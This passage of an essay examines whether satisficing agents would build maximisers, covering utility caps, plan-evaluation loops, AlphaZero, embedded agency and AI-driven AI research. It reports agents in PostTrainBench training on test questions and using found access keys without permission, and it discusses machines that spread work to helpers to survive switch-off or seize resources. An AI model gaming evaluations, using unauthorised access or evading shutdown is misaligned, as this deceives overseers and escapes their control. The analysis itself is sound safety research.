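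Another commenter thought that building was the main problem and that Armstrong's emphasis on becoming a maximiser was misplaced. The commenter argued that making a maximising "resource-gathering minion" is often an easy and effective way to get enough of something, and that the minion may go on working unsupervised after its maker is satisfied. The commenter was apparently Tim Tyler, since the comment mentions its writer's 2009 essay about "stopping superintelligences". In *Stopping Superintelligence*, Tyler considers how to make a very capable machine that does not mind being switched off. He thinks the task is fairly tractable, but that it can be difficult to decide what counts as the machine, because it may have built other machines or hired other agents to do its work. People could then switch it off and find all its helpers still working on the original task.

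Suppose a satisficer wants nine paperclips and builds a helper that makes three a day. After three days the satisficer has enough and turns to something else. If nobody intervenes, the helper will have made 3,000 paperclips by day 1,000, and many more if it has also built copies of itself. The satisficer has no reason to switch the helper off, because the expected number of paperclips has been at least nine all along, and switching it off would take effort without serving the satisficer's goal. A person would probably stop the helper, but only because people also care about other things, such as the metal, the noise or the neighbours.

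Tyler sees further reasons for a machine to use helpers. Helpers add to its power, and a machine that expects people to try to switch it off can protect itself by spreading its work among many helpers. He also describes a dilemma about giving a machine a switch-off date. If the machine cares about what happens after that date, it has reason to leave helpers behind to look after its interests. If it does not care, it has no reason to avoid problems that appear only later, such as the effects of its waste. His main remedy is to have the machine treat the helpers it makes as parts of its own body, so that switching itself off includes switching them off. A satisficer designed with this rule would at least have a reason to switch off the helper.

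### Permitted is not the same as preferred

Armstrong's title claims that satisficers *want* to become maximisers. One commenter under the post asked whether a satisficer would be happy to stay as it was if its expected utility was already high enough. The reply was that becoming a maximiser would be enough to meet the satisficer's requirement, while staying a satisficer might not be. That is true of Sally, but in most cases making a maximiser is only one of several ways a satisficer can reach its threshold.

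Armstrong explained the logic more exactly in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017). Given two policies p and q, a maximiser picks p if E(U|p) > E(U|q). A satisficer in effect gives a policy 1 point if its expected utility reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. If p has the higher expected utility, it gets at least as many points as q, but the two may tie. So the satisficer can always choose what a maximiser would choose, but when both policies reach the threshold it may equally choose q. The 2011 inequality shows that the satisficer is permitted to make a maximiser whenever it has some other way to succeed, but not that it will.

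Whether a satisficer makes a maximiser depends on how it chooses among acceptable options, which the definition of a satisficer leaves open. It may consider options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, as a commenter on the 2011 post suggested. It will then make a maximiser only if that option comes up before any other acceptable one. If easy options come up first, and making a maximiser is easy, Armstrong's conclusion follows. But for a task such as bending nine pieces of wire, almost any search would reach the option of bending the wire before that of designing a new kind of agent.

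A satisficer may also choose the acceptable option that uses the fewest resources, and its choice then depends on which resources it counts. Suppose it needs nine hours to make nine paperclips by hand and one hour to write a program that will make paperclips without limit. Both plans reach the threshold. If the satisficer counts only its own working time, it writes the program. If it also counts the steel, electricity and machine time that the program will use, writing the program uses far more resources than any other available plan. Another commenter on the 2011 post defined a satisficer as an agent that maximises its tally of paperclips minus a penalty for its own optimising effort, so that it stops when one more paperclip would add more to the penalty than to the tally. Such an agent could still pass the work to a separate machine whose effort it did not subtract.

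*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes a similar weakness. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so its thinking uses up time and energy. The paper suggests that a penalty on thinking could lead such an agent to optimise less hard, but predicts that for any penalty people specify, some of the best strategies will involve dodging it. Even a rough penalty may still help, because an agent that searches less hard is less likely to find those strategies. This is less reassuring about delegation, because getting another machine to do the thinking is one of the most obvious ways to avoid a penalty on one's own, and an agent would not need to search hard to find it.

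The reason an agent has limited aims also matters. Chappell (2017) contrasts two accounts of satisficing. Economists, following Herbert Simon, introduced it as a way to save effort in searching, which makes it a means to maximising. The philosopher Michael Slote held that it can be rational to choose a worse option even when a better one would require no extra sacrifice. An agent of Simon's kind would take the best option if finding it took no effort, so it would gain from a machine that could find it easily. An agent that agrees with Slote that having enough is a good reason to stop has no use for the extra paperclips, and may well want the machine to stop too.

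### A threshold on the average and a cap on the total

A commenter on the 2011 post noticed that "content with nine paperclips" can describe two different agents. Armstrong's satisficer has a threshold on expected utility. It works out the expected number of paperclips and checks whether that reaches 9, so it values an option at min(E[U], 9). The other agent has a cap on utility itself. It ignores every paperclip after the ninth in each possible outcome and then takes the average, so it values an option at E[min(U, 9)].

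The two agree whenever the result is certain, but they can disagree completely about gambles. The commenter's example was a 1 in 10^100 chance of getting 10^101 paperclips. The expected number is 10, so the agent with the threshold finds the gamble acceptable, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. The agent with the cap values the gamble at 9 × 10^-100, which is practically zero.

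Another commenter offered a choice that is easier to imagine. One option gives a 90 per cent chance of a vast number of paperclips, N, and a 10 per cent chance of none. The other gives 20 paperclips for certain.

| How the agent values an option | 90% chance of N paperclips | 20 paperclips for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser: E[U] | 0.9 × N | 20 |
| Threshold: min(E[U], 9) | 9 | 9 |
| Cap: E[min(U, 9)] | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 9 |

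The agent with the threshold is indifferent between the options, so by its own standard it loses nothing by letting a U-maximiser choose for it. The maximiser takes the gamble. The agent with the cap would lose 0.9 by letting the same machine choose, so a machine built to act for it has to maximise min(U, 9), the function the agent maximises itself.

A cap also removes Sally's reason to send a maximiser to the game show. If paperclips after the ninth are worth nothing to her, the program's 10 paperclips count as 9, and her expected value is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5 whoever plays.

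One participant in the discussion argued that the agent with the threshold should still prefer the 20 paperclips, because the gamble leaves a 1 in 10 chance that it will later find itself with none. But this agent only needs an option that reaches the threshold when it chooses, and it does not have to stay there afterwards. Designers could add a rule that the expected number must never fall below 9 afterwards, but a reply pointed out that the agent could easily obey it by blinding itself or switching itself off once it reached the threshold, because no bad news could then lower its expectations.

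Commenters also disagreed about which of the two agents should be called a "satisficer". One critic thought that being satisfied belongs inside the utility function, and that Armstrong had reached his conclusion only by leaving it out. The two sides eventually agreed that satisficers either are maximisers already or quickly become maximisers. This is true of the agent with the cap, which is a maximiser with limited aims because it maximises the expected value of a fixed function. The claim is too strong for the agent with the threshold, which may make a maximiser but usually does not have to.

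### Whether a cap makes a maximiser safe

An agent whose utility is capped at nine paperclips can still gain by becoming more certain that nine will exist. If the probability that nine paperclips will exist at the end is p, its score is 9 × p. At 99.9 per cent the score is 8.991, and at 99.9999 per cent it is 8.999991. The gain is less than a hundredth of a paperclip, but nothing else in the utility function counts against it. So the agent has reason to make spares, guard them, and repeatedly check that they are still there. It could also build more maximisers with the same cap to do the guarding and checking. Armstrong's post mentions obsessive counting as the typical fault of bounded utility. One reply to the post described an agent that wanted exactly nine paperclips and took over the universe to be more certain of the number.

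A cap does make an agent more cautious while it is weak. As another commenter observed, trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and might end in defeat, so an agent with limited aims may prefer to make modest requests that people are likely to grant. Suppose a capped agent is 99.9 per cent sure of keeping its nine paperclips. It could try to seize a country's factories with a 70 per cent chance of success, but if it failed, its opponents would destroy it and its paperclips. Trying is worth at most 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 paperclips, less than the 8.991 it already expects. An uncapped maximiser that expected a billion paperclips from the factories would value the attempt at 700 million and go ahead. But the cap gives people little protection from an agent they could not stop. Once its chance of success rose above 99.9 per cent, the capped agent would try too, provided that controlling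 the factories made its paperclips safer still.

No one has observed an AI system behaving like this. *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* (2026) suggests training on open-ended tasks as one way AI models could come to have goals with no stopping point. In the discussion of that question, Young replied that there was so far no empirical basis for the worry that a system might become a maximiser to be more certain of success, and that models trained to be helpful do stop when they finish a task. This is fair evidence against endless checking by current assistants, but weaker evidence about an agent that really maximised a capped function, because nobody has shown that these assistants maximise one.

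### Wanting enough of several things

Armstrong's satisficer wants enough of a single thing, while the agents DragonGod had in mind care about many. A commenter on the 2011 post objected that the argument fails for an agent that wants enough of several things, since maximising one may leave too little of another. Suppose the manager of an island wants at least 100 trees and at least 20 nesting birds, and hands the island to a machine that maximises trees. The machine grows 10,000 trees and clears the open ground, leaving only three birds, so the manager has failed.

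Somebody replied that several thresholds can always be turned into one, though the combined test is not quite equivalent to the original ones. If the agent wants E(U1) > N1 and E(U2) > N2, it can define U3 = min(U1 − N1, U2 − N2) and require that E(U3) > 0. For the island, U3 is the smaller of the tree surplus and the bird surplus. Suppose a plan is equally likely to produce 130 trees and 10 birds or 80 trees and 40 birds. It averages 105 trees and 25 birds, so it passes both original tests. But U3 is −10 in the first case and −20 in the second, so its average is −15 and the plan fails the combined test.

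Still, a plan that passes the combined test always passes the separate ones. So if any plan can make E(U3) positive, a competent U3-maximiser will satisfy the manager, and the manager may build one. The manager will have to include everything it wants enough of in the function, which is much more work than telling a machine to count trees. The commenter who raised the objection thought that this might also make the machine safer. As a function includes more things, anything left out is more likely to be connected to something included, which should make it harder for the machine to neglect the missing thing completely. Since humans care about hundreds or thousands of things, a function that included many of them might protect many of the others.

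This is a plausible guess, but nobody in the thread tested it. A powerful optimiser looks for unusual ways to get one thing without the others that normally come with it, such as keeping the required number of birds alive in cages. The objection itself is stronger. An agent that wants enough of many things is not free to give a powerful machine control of everything and tell it to maximise just one of them. It can still build a machine with a narrow goal if the machine's influence stays small.

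### Agents that aim for a range

A satisficer may hand its affairs to a maximiser because no result is ever too good for it. Armstrong's 2017 post describes agents for which a result can be too good, since they want expected utility to stay inside a range. In his example, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility above 4 and below 6. Chance will remove one of the three actions, and the agent must then choose between the other two. It can therefore face three equally likely pairs, and a policy specifies what it would take from each. There are eight policies that do not involve a coin toss:

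| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 10 and 0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 (the U-maximiser) |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |

Only the top two policies are acceptable, and both make cyclic choices. An agent following the first takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0. No utility function can produce such a cycle, so neither policy comes from maximising one. A U-maximiser would reach 8.33, which is too high. An agent of this kind would therefore refuse to become a U-maximiser or to let one make all its choices.

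The agent need not adopt one of these policies in advance. It can wait to see which action chance removes, take the 5 if it is available, and toss a coin between 0 and 10 if it is not. Its expected utility is then 5 whichever pair it faces. But Armstrong shows that this solution depends on the numbers. If the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, the two circular policies still average 5, but an agent that waits and then has to choose between 0 and 4 cannot get more than 4. It does better to commit to a circular policy before it learns the pair, either by changing itself or by building a device to choose for it. Such a device would not be a maximiser, so these agents can have reason to build successors unlike themselves without building maximisers. A reply under the post says that the design is highly unstable and usually turns itself into something else very quickly.

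An agent that aims to keep its expected utility within a range can still build maximisers. In the example with 0, 5 and 10, the agent could toss a coin and let a U-maximiser choose if it lands heads, and a U-minimiser if it lands tails. Its expected utility would be 0.5 × 8.33 + 0.5 × 1.67 = 5, the middle of the range. It could also build a maximiser with a different utility function, which gives 1 to any result between 4 and 6 and 0 to everything else. That machine chooses 5 whenever it can and is indifferent between 0 and 10. If it settles ties by tossing a coin, the agent's expected utility is again 5. If the range were wide enough to include 8.33, the agent could let the U-maximiser make every choice.

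Armstrong acknowledges the main weakness, that the agent may mix extreme optimisation with deliberate inefficiency. How dangerous the mixture is depends on what the agent measures. Suppose it wants an expected total of about five paperclips and could switch on a machine that would make a trillion. If it relied on chance alone, it could switch the machine on with a probability of only 5 in a trillion, and people would have little to fear. But it could also switch the machine on for certain and have a second machine destroy all but five of the paperclips. The total would be right, although the first machine would already have used up the steel and the land. Chance alone becomes dangerous when utility runs only from 0 to 1. A reply under the post describes an agent that wants an expected utility between 0.8 and 1. It can accept a plan with a 90 per cent chance of scoring 1 and a 10 per cent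 chance of scoring 0, which could mean running a maximiser nine times out of ten.

Researchers have since tried to turn this idea into usable designs. Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, describes an agent that keeps its expected total inside an interval by choosing at random between two candidate actions. If one action has an expected total of 2 and the other 10, the agent can aim for 5 by taking the second with probability 3/8, since 2 + (3/8) × 8 = 5. Many pairs of actions can give the same expected total, and Heitzig uses performance and safety criteria to choose among them. The interval alone would not rule out a pair that included switching on a maximiser, so the safety criteria would have to rule it out. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues,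 2024) extends the approach to agents with targets for several quantities at once, like the manager with its trees and birds.

*Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023) adapted standard learning algorithms so that an agent aims for a set expected gain instead of the largest one. In experiments, early results were promising in multi-armed bandits, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown pay-offs, but less so beyond them. An agent in a bandit problem cannot build anything, so success there is no evidence about whether it would make a maximiser if it had the chance.

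## Whether a bounded agent could build a maximiser that works

DragonGod argued in the 2023 exchange that an agent may have good reasons to build a maximiser and still not know how. If that is right, it matters little what agents with malleable values would like to build.

### DragonGod's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Capable systems that work in the real world come only from search-like processes, which try variations and keep what does well. Evolution is one such process. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network through a long series of small corrections, is another.
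2. These processes produce systems with malleable values and do not produce maximisers.
3. So nobody knows how to build a competent maximiser, even on purpose.
4. Future intelligent systems will not know either.

DragonGod accepts that people can program fixed goals in simplified virtual environments, so the argument concerns competence outside them. A footnote to *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?* cites AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 recognised objects in photographs much better than earlier programs. DragonGod had the impression that humans cannot match AlexNet with an explicitly designed algorithm, and thought that matching the learning behind human thought was much harder. DragonGod concluded that learning is the only way to create capable intelligent systems under our laws of physics.

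The commenter who first suggested building a maximiser replied that not knowing how to do it now proves little. People might know how in five years, or AI characters run by language models might learn within weeks of "waking up". The commenter argued that to rule out maximisers, DragonGod would have to show that they are impossible in principle, even for somebody determined to make one. The commenter thought they were possible because one can always put a mind inside a plan-evaluation loop, a program that takes plans from the mind and carries out whichever scores best. They conceded that this would be a strange and inefficient algorithm, and a very bad idea for most goals, but expected its efficiency to improve if people worked at it.

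DragonGod is largely right that capable systems depend on learning. The leading AI systems of 2026 all have neural networks at their centre, and nobody could have written those networks by hand. But engineers surround each network with handwritten programs that control when the network runs, what happens to its output and when the system stops. Somebody might similarly assemble a maximiser from trained parts, even if training alone never produced one.

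The claim that search-like processes never produce maximisers is less certain. Evolution has run on only one planet. Engineers have trained broadly capable networks for only a few years, mostly on human writing, which would pass on human habits regardless of what gradient descent favours by itself. Measurements of coherence in current models are limited in the same way, because they show what today's training produces, not what training aimed at a maximiser could produce.

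The prediction about future systems is the weakest part of the argument, because DragonGod gives no reason why a builder with more knowledge, more computing power and better tools would get stuck where people were stuck in 2023. The commenter's timetable of weeks or years is also a guess. But the commenter describes a specific design, which can be examined without knowing when anyone will be able to build it.

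### The loop, step by step

A plan-evaluation loop works like this:

1. A planner proposes several plans.
2. A model of the world predicts what might follow from each plan, and how likely each result is.
3. A fixed utility function U scores each predicted result.
4. The program works out the expected utility of each plan and picks the plan with the highest.
5. The program carries out the first part of that plan, observes what happens, and starts again.

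When the loop contains a mind, the mind proposes options and predicts their results, while U determines the choice. A company could work in a similar way. Its staff suggest projects and forecast the results, and a clerk follows a written rule to approve whichever project has the highest expected profit. The company's choices come close to maximising profit, even though the staff and the clerk all have ordinary mixed values.

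Suppose that U counts units of some product and that the planner has proposed three plans:

| Plan | Chance of success, according to the model | Units if it succeeds | Expected units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| Long shot | 5% | 300 | 15 |

The loop picks the long shot. But if the long shot's true chance of success is only 2 per cent, it is worth 0.02 × 300 = 6 units, less than either of the other plans. It beats the moderate plan only if its true chance is above 12 ÷ 300, or 4 per cent, so an error of little more than one percentage point is enough to make the loop choose badly.

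The loop is especially prone to errors of this kind, because a plan that the model overrates is more likely to rank first than one it underrates. Suppose there are 100 plans, each worth 10 units, and the model's estimates are typically off by about 2 in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be around 15, which is 5 too high. With 10,000 plans, it will be nearly 18, although every plan is still worth 10. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. A more inventive planner makes the problem worse unless the model also improves.

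One partial remedy is to give less weight to estimates that have little evidence behind them. Suppose long shots of this kind succeed about 1 per cent of the time. If the loop averages that rate with its model's estimate of 5 per cent, it will put the chance of success at 3 per cent and the plan's value at 9 units, and it will choose the moderate plan. A loop can also learn roughly how often a long shot succeeds by trying it hundreds of times, but only if each attempt uses few resources. It cannot do this with a plan that uses up everything it has. The optimiser's curse therefore does most damage when the loop considers large, unfamiliar gambles. It does much less in familiar work, where the model has plenty of results to learn from, and a loop could be very effective there.

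Using a mind as a component causes other problems. If the mind dislikes clearing villages, it might predict that a plan to clear one would produce 20 trees when it would really produce 200. The system's choices would then reflect the mind's values as well as U. The system also needs a way to calculate U from a description of the predicted state. Counting trees is easy, but if a language model scores how good each outcome is, the scores may change with the wording of the description, and the system may end up with contextual values. So a builder who wants the most reliably fixed goal has to choose something easy to measure, which may be far from what the builder cares about. The machine also might not keep to its builder's goals.

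Humans may already have something like this loop. A commenter on DragonGod's second post suggested that people have more of a conscious outer loop than other animals, and that it gives them more power over their separate impulses. The commenter admitted that this was not a precise empirical argument, but it fits the fact that people can adopt a goal that means nothing to them, such as winning an unfamiliar board game, and plan for it competently all evening. A mind that can do this would work well as a component of a plan-evaluation loop. People stop when they get bored, but the program around such a mind would keep prompting it for plans.

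### Why exact maximisation is out of reach

The best-known mathematical description of an ideal maximiser is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use it to show how far ideal agents are from physical ones. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. AIXI drops the programs that conflict with what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over those that remain. (It maximises a reward signal and not a utility function over states, but the difficulty is the same.)

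Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer could run it, however fast. Its calculations would require the output of every possible program. Some programs run for ever without producing an answer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all.

Exact planning usually takes too much computation, even for an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If the agent has ten possible actions at each step and plans twenty steps ahead, there are 10^20 sequences to compare. A computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years. Planning thirty steps ahead would take ten billion times longer. Uncertainty adds to the work, because a full plan must then specify what to do after each possible observation. Clever methods can skip most of the sequences in many problems,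 but no known method is fast for all planning problems.

An optimiser built by a bounded agent will therefore also be bounded. It can still count as a maximiser if it searches for plans that score higher on one fixed function, and if more computing power or better knowledge would generally bring its choices closer to the best by that function. A chess program given twice as long to think gets better at winning but keeps the same aim, whereas a person with malleable values who is given another week to think about a career may come to want something different.

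By this definition, maximisers can be very weak. A student could write a plan-evaluation loop in an afternoon that would qualify but be useless outside a toy problem. DragonGod and the commenter disagree about whether anyone could build a maximiser that acts well in the real world.

The commenter's loop would start at a disadvantage. If it has the mind inside it forecast the results of 1,000 plans, at a minute each, it will spend nearly 17 hours on a decision that the mind alone might make at once. It could consider only five plans proposed by the mind, but then it could never choose a plan that the mind didn't think of. The loop will become competitive only if somebody can make the proposals good enough for a short search to find an excellent plan.

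### AlphaZero

People have built a maximiser that works for board games. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero has a neural network, which learns, and a look-ahead program, which its designers wrote. For each position, the network produces a probability for each legal move, which indicates how promising the move is, and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The look-ahead program uses these numbers to choose which continuations to explore, and normally plays the move it has explored most often.

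AlphaZero started with a random network and played against itself. After each batch of games, its designers' training program adjusted the network to predict the moves that look-ahead had favoured and the results of the games. With better predictions, look-ahead found better moves, which gave the network better examples to learn from. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, 155 times, lost 6 times and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

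AlphaZero is good evidence that a loop can become efficient, because its learned judgement let it skip nearly everything that a cruder program would have had to check. It also shows that a system can depend on learning and still have a fixed goal. Its way of evaluating positions came from gradient descent, not from its designers, but the whole system always plays to win because they built that goal into the scoring.

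AlphaZero also has some protection against the optimiser's curse. Its designers pointed out that a search that always keeps the highest estimate also keeps the largest error. AlphaZero averages the estimates from many continuations, so the errors tend to cancel out.

DragonGod could reply that chess is exactly the kind of simplified environment that the argument sets aside. Compare it with the island from the earlier examples, which a system manages in order to have as many trees as possible in ten years:

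| | Chess | The island |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | The rules determine every legal move | Nobody has a complete list |
| Result of an action | The rules determine the next position exactly | A model has to predict it, and may be wrong |
| Final score | Win, draw or loss at the end of a game | The number of trees after ten years |
| Practice | Tens of millions of games against itself | One island and one attempt |

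The second row matters less than it may seem to. MuZero, a later program that DeepMind described in 2019, matched AlphaZero's strength even though it planned with a learned model of each game instead of the rules. But MuZero still had a clear score and as much practice as its designers could pay for. A system that manages an island, a company or a country would have neither. It could practise in a simulation, but it would then learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes.

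AlphaEvolve, a more recent system, puts a language model inside a loop. The model proposes changes to computer programs, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and an evolutionary search selects which candidates to develop further. AlphaEvolve's makers reported improvements on mathematical and computing problems, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes the system in a survey of attempts to automate research. A language model contains far more information about the world than a chess network does, so AlphaEvolve is closer to the commenter's idea of a mind inside a loop. But AlphaEvolve can test each program by running it, so it doesn't have to predict how well the program will work. A loop that compares plans for acting in the world is much harder to build, because nobody can try out most of those plans first.

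### A planner inside the world it plans for

AlphaZero can also ignore itself, since nothing on a chessboard affects the computer it runs on. Demski and Garrabrant describe a character in a similar position, Alexei, who plays a video game. He is outside the game, can hold all of it in his head, and can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. Their other character, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it, and she has to reason about her own choices too.

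One LessWrong commenter concluded that ideal maximisers are physically impossible. Classical expected-utility theory treats an agent's calculations as using no energy and giving off no heat, and treats its hardware as separate from the world its utility function describes. The commenter added that the theory cannot deal with agents that modify themselves or meet copies of themselves.

Demski and Garrabrant give an example of how badly an agent's reasoning about itself can go wrong. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

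Now let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. P would then be true, because in formal logic "if I take the $10, I get nothing" counts as true whenever the agent does not take the $10. The agent can work this out, so it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a statement is provable whenever one can prove that its provability implies its truth. So if the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of P and takes the $5, and more thinking does not correct the mistake.

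A plan-evaluation loop can avoid this trap because it does not have to prove anything about its own choice. It predicts that taking the $5 would yield $5 and taking the $10 would yield $10, so it takes the $10. It treats itself as if it were outside the world, like Alexei. This is false for any real machine, but it does little harm in many tasks. A program that plans deliveries, for example, can ignore the heat from its processor. The loop will do worse if its results depend on how it thinks, for instance if rivals can predict its decisions or if it has to decide whether to edit its own code. A machine powerful enough to worry people would probably face such problems often.

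So the objection rules out an ideal maximiser but leaves bounded ones possible, with weaknesses that may matter more as they become more capable. It also gives DragonGod some support. Demski and Garrabrant say that theory does not yet explain how an agent inside the world can optimise, except by finding things it does not understand and testing whether they achieve its goal. But people have built working systems without a full theory, including language models. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that searching a rich enough set of possibilities this way may turn up optimisers with goals of their own. For example, a loop that looked for ways to make money might adopt a trading program that did its own planning and pursued a conflicting goal.

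### Turning many preferences into one function

A builder also needs a utility function to put in the loop. A function that counts trees is easy to write, but one that covers everything the builder values is much harder, because the builder's preferences may conflict.

Suppose a builder prefers a forest to a lake, a lake to a meadow, and a meadow to a forest. No ranking agrees with all three preferences, so the builder has to give one up. Three options have only six possible rankings, but ten have about 3.6 million and twenty have about 2.4 × 10^18. Computer scientists know of no method that always finds the ranking that overturns the fewest preferences and stays fast as the number of options grows. A commenter on DragonGod's second post raised this difficulty and left open whether approximations would be easier. They often are for this problem, and a bounded builder could accept a ranking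 that was nearly the best.

Computing power alone would not be enough, though. The three preferences are equally strong, so they don't determine which one the builder should drop. The builder would also have to turn a ranking into a utility function by specifying how much better a forest is than a lake, so that the machine can choose between a certain lake and a 50 per cent chance of a forest. And if DragonGod is right, some of the builder's values depend on context in a way that no single function over states can capture, so any function the builder writes will misrepresent those values in some contexts.

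All of this makes it difficult to build a maximiser that serves its builder well, but the loop will also run on an inaccurate utility function. A builder that arbitrarily ranked the forest first could still end up with a machine that was extremely good at growing forests.

### What AI systems could build by 2026

The commenter expected AI systems to become capable builders themselves, and by 2026 they were doing much of the work of making new AI systems. In September of that year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At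 AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did under 1 per cent of the total work at AL4 in February and 26 per cent in August. By August over nine-tenths of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes the method. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from them. It arranged these into a hierarchy of 542 task categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic therefore used its own models to judge its own models, and the results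 cover only one company. Still, the index is a useful addition to benchmarks, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns may not reflect how far AI has automated research in practice.

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do research without close direction. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a certain kind of model is given data that no longer resembles what it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model use, additional credits for experiments, and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the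 other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments, fixing broken computing environments and producing complete papers. But they tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too early. When AI reviewers criticised the research, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent the money in just over two days but failed in similar ways.

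Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the researchers who ran the study were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. Both companies have released stronger models since. Even so, the result suggests which parts of a maximiser a mid-2026 AI system could have built. Writing a plan-evaluation loop around an existing language model is engineering, and these agents could probably have done it. Making the loop good at predicting and acting in the open world would probably take new ideas, and the agents were poor at developing those.

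AI agents do better when they have a fixed score to improve. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

Researchers have also set AI agents to train other models. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has ten hours and one powerful graphics processor to improve a small language model's score on a particular test, such as a set of mathematics problems. The model has had only its basic training. When the benchmark appeared in March, models trained by the best agent scored 23.2 per cent on average, compared with 51.1 per cent for versions of the same models that their own developers had trained to follow instructions.

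*TrainExplorer* (2026) raised the agents' score to 39.02. The untrained models score 7.53, so the agents closed nearly three quarters of the gap between those models and the developers' versions, up from a little over a third. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could prepare a model for one test at a time, while the developers' versions have to be good at many things. The agents' models also remained far behind in some subjects, such as competition mathematics, where they scored 11.39 on one set of problems and the developers' versions scored 29.17.

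TrainExplorer works much like a plan-evaluation loop. One agent proposes a change to the training method, another carries it out, and a third compares the new score with the old one and records what the change seems to have achieved. The agents change one component at a time and choose among strategies drawn from a library of more than 300 research papers. The system then returns the trained model that scored highest. The same language model scored 31.70 in Claude Code, a general-purpose programming tool, so a loop designed for the task added more than seven points. That supports the commenter's view that people can make such loops more efficient. But TrainExplorer can measure each plan's result within hours, and does not need a model that predicts what would happen over ten years.

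None of these systems built a maximiser. The models that came out of *PostTrainBench* and *TrainExplorer* answer questions, write programs and call software tools, and no one has shown that they pursue a fixed function over states of the world. The search that produced them aimed at a fixed score, but it searched among training methods and stopped at its ten-hour limit. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) similarly aims to produce a better trainer. It describes a large supply of practice tasks that let models learn from experience how to train other models.

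The agents in *PostTrainBench* also found unintended ways to raise their scores. Some trained their models on the test questions, some downloaded a model that a developer had already trained, and others used access keys they found, without permission, to generate training data. AlphaZero had no comparable way to win at chess, because it could choose only legal moves. A loop that acts in the world has no complete list of permitted actions, so a builder could give it a precise score and still be surprised by the plan it chose.

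## Whether the built optimiser would keep its builder's goals

A builder that knew how to make a capable maximiser would still have to make one that pursued the builder's goals. Any agent that makes something more capable than itself has this problem, including an AI system, though people usually discuss it as a problem for humans, whose machines may become more capable than they are and pursue different goals. If the problem is hard enough, agents that understand it may decide not to build. That would give DragonGod some of what the pill argument lacks, which is a reason for agents with malleable values to be reflectively stable as well as reflectively consistent.

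### Trusting a machine one cannot predict

Demski and Garrabrant call this problem robust delegation, a name Garrabrant introduced in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). A limited agent builds a more powerful machine and wants it to serve the agent's goals. The agent starts out in control because it decides exactly what to build, but the machine's greater intelligence makes that control hard to keep. Monarchs have a similar problem with their heirs, as do founders who want an organisation to stick to its purpose after they are gone.

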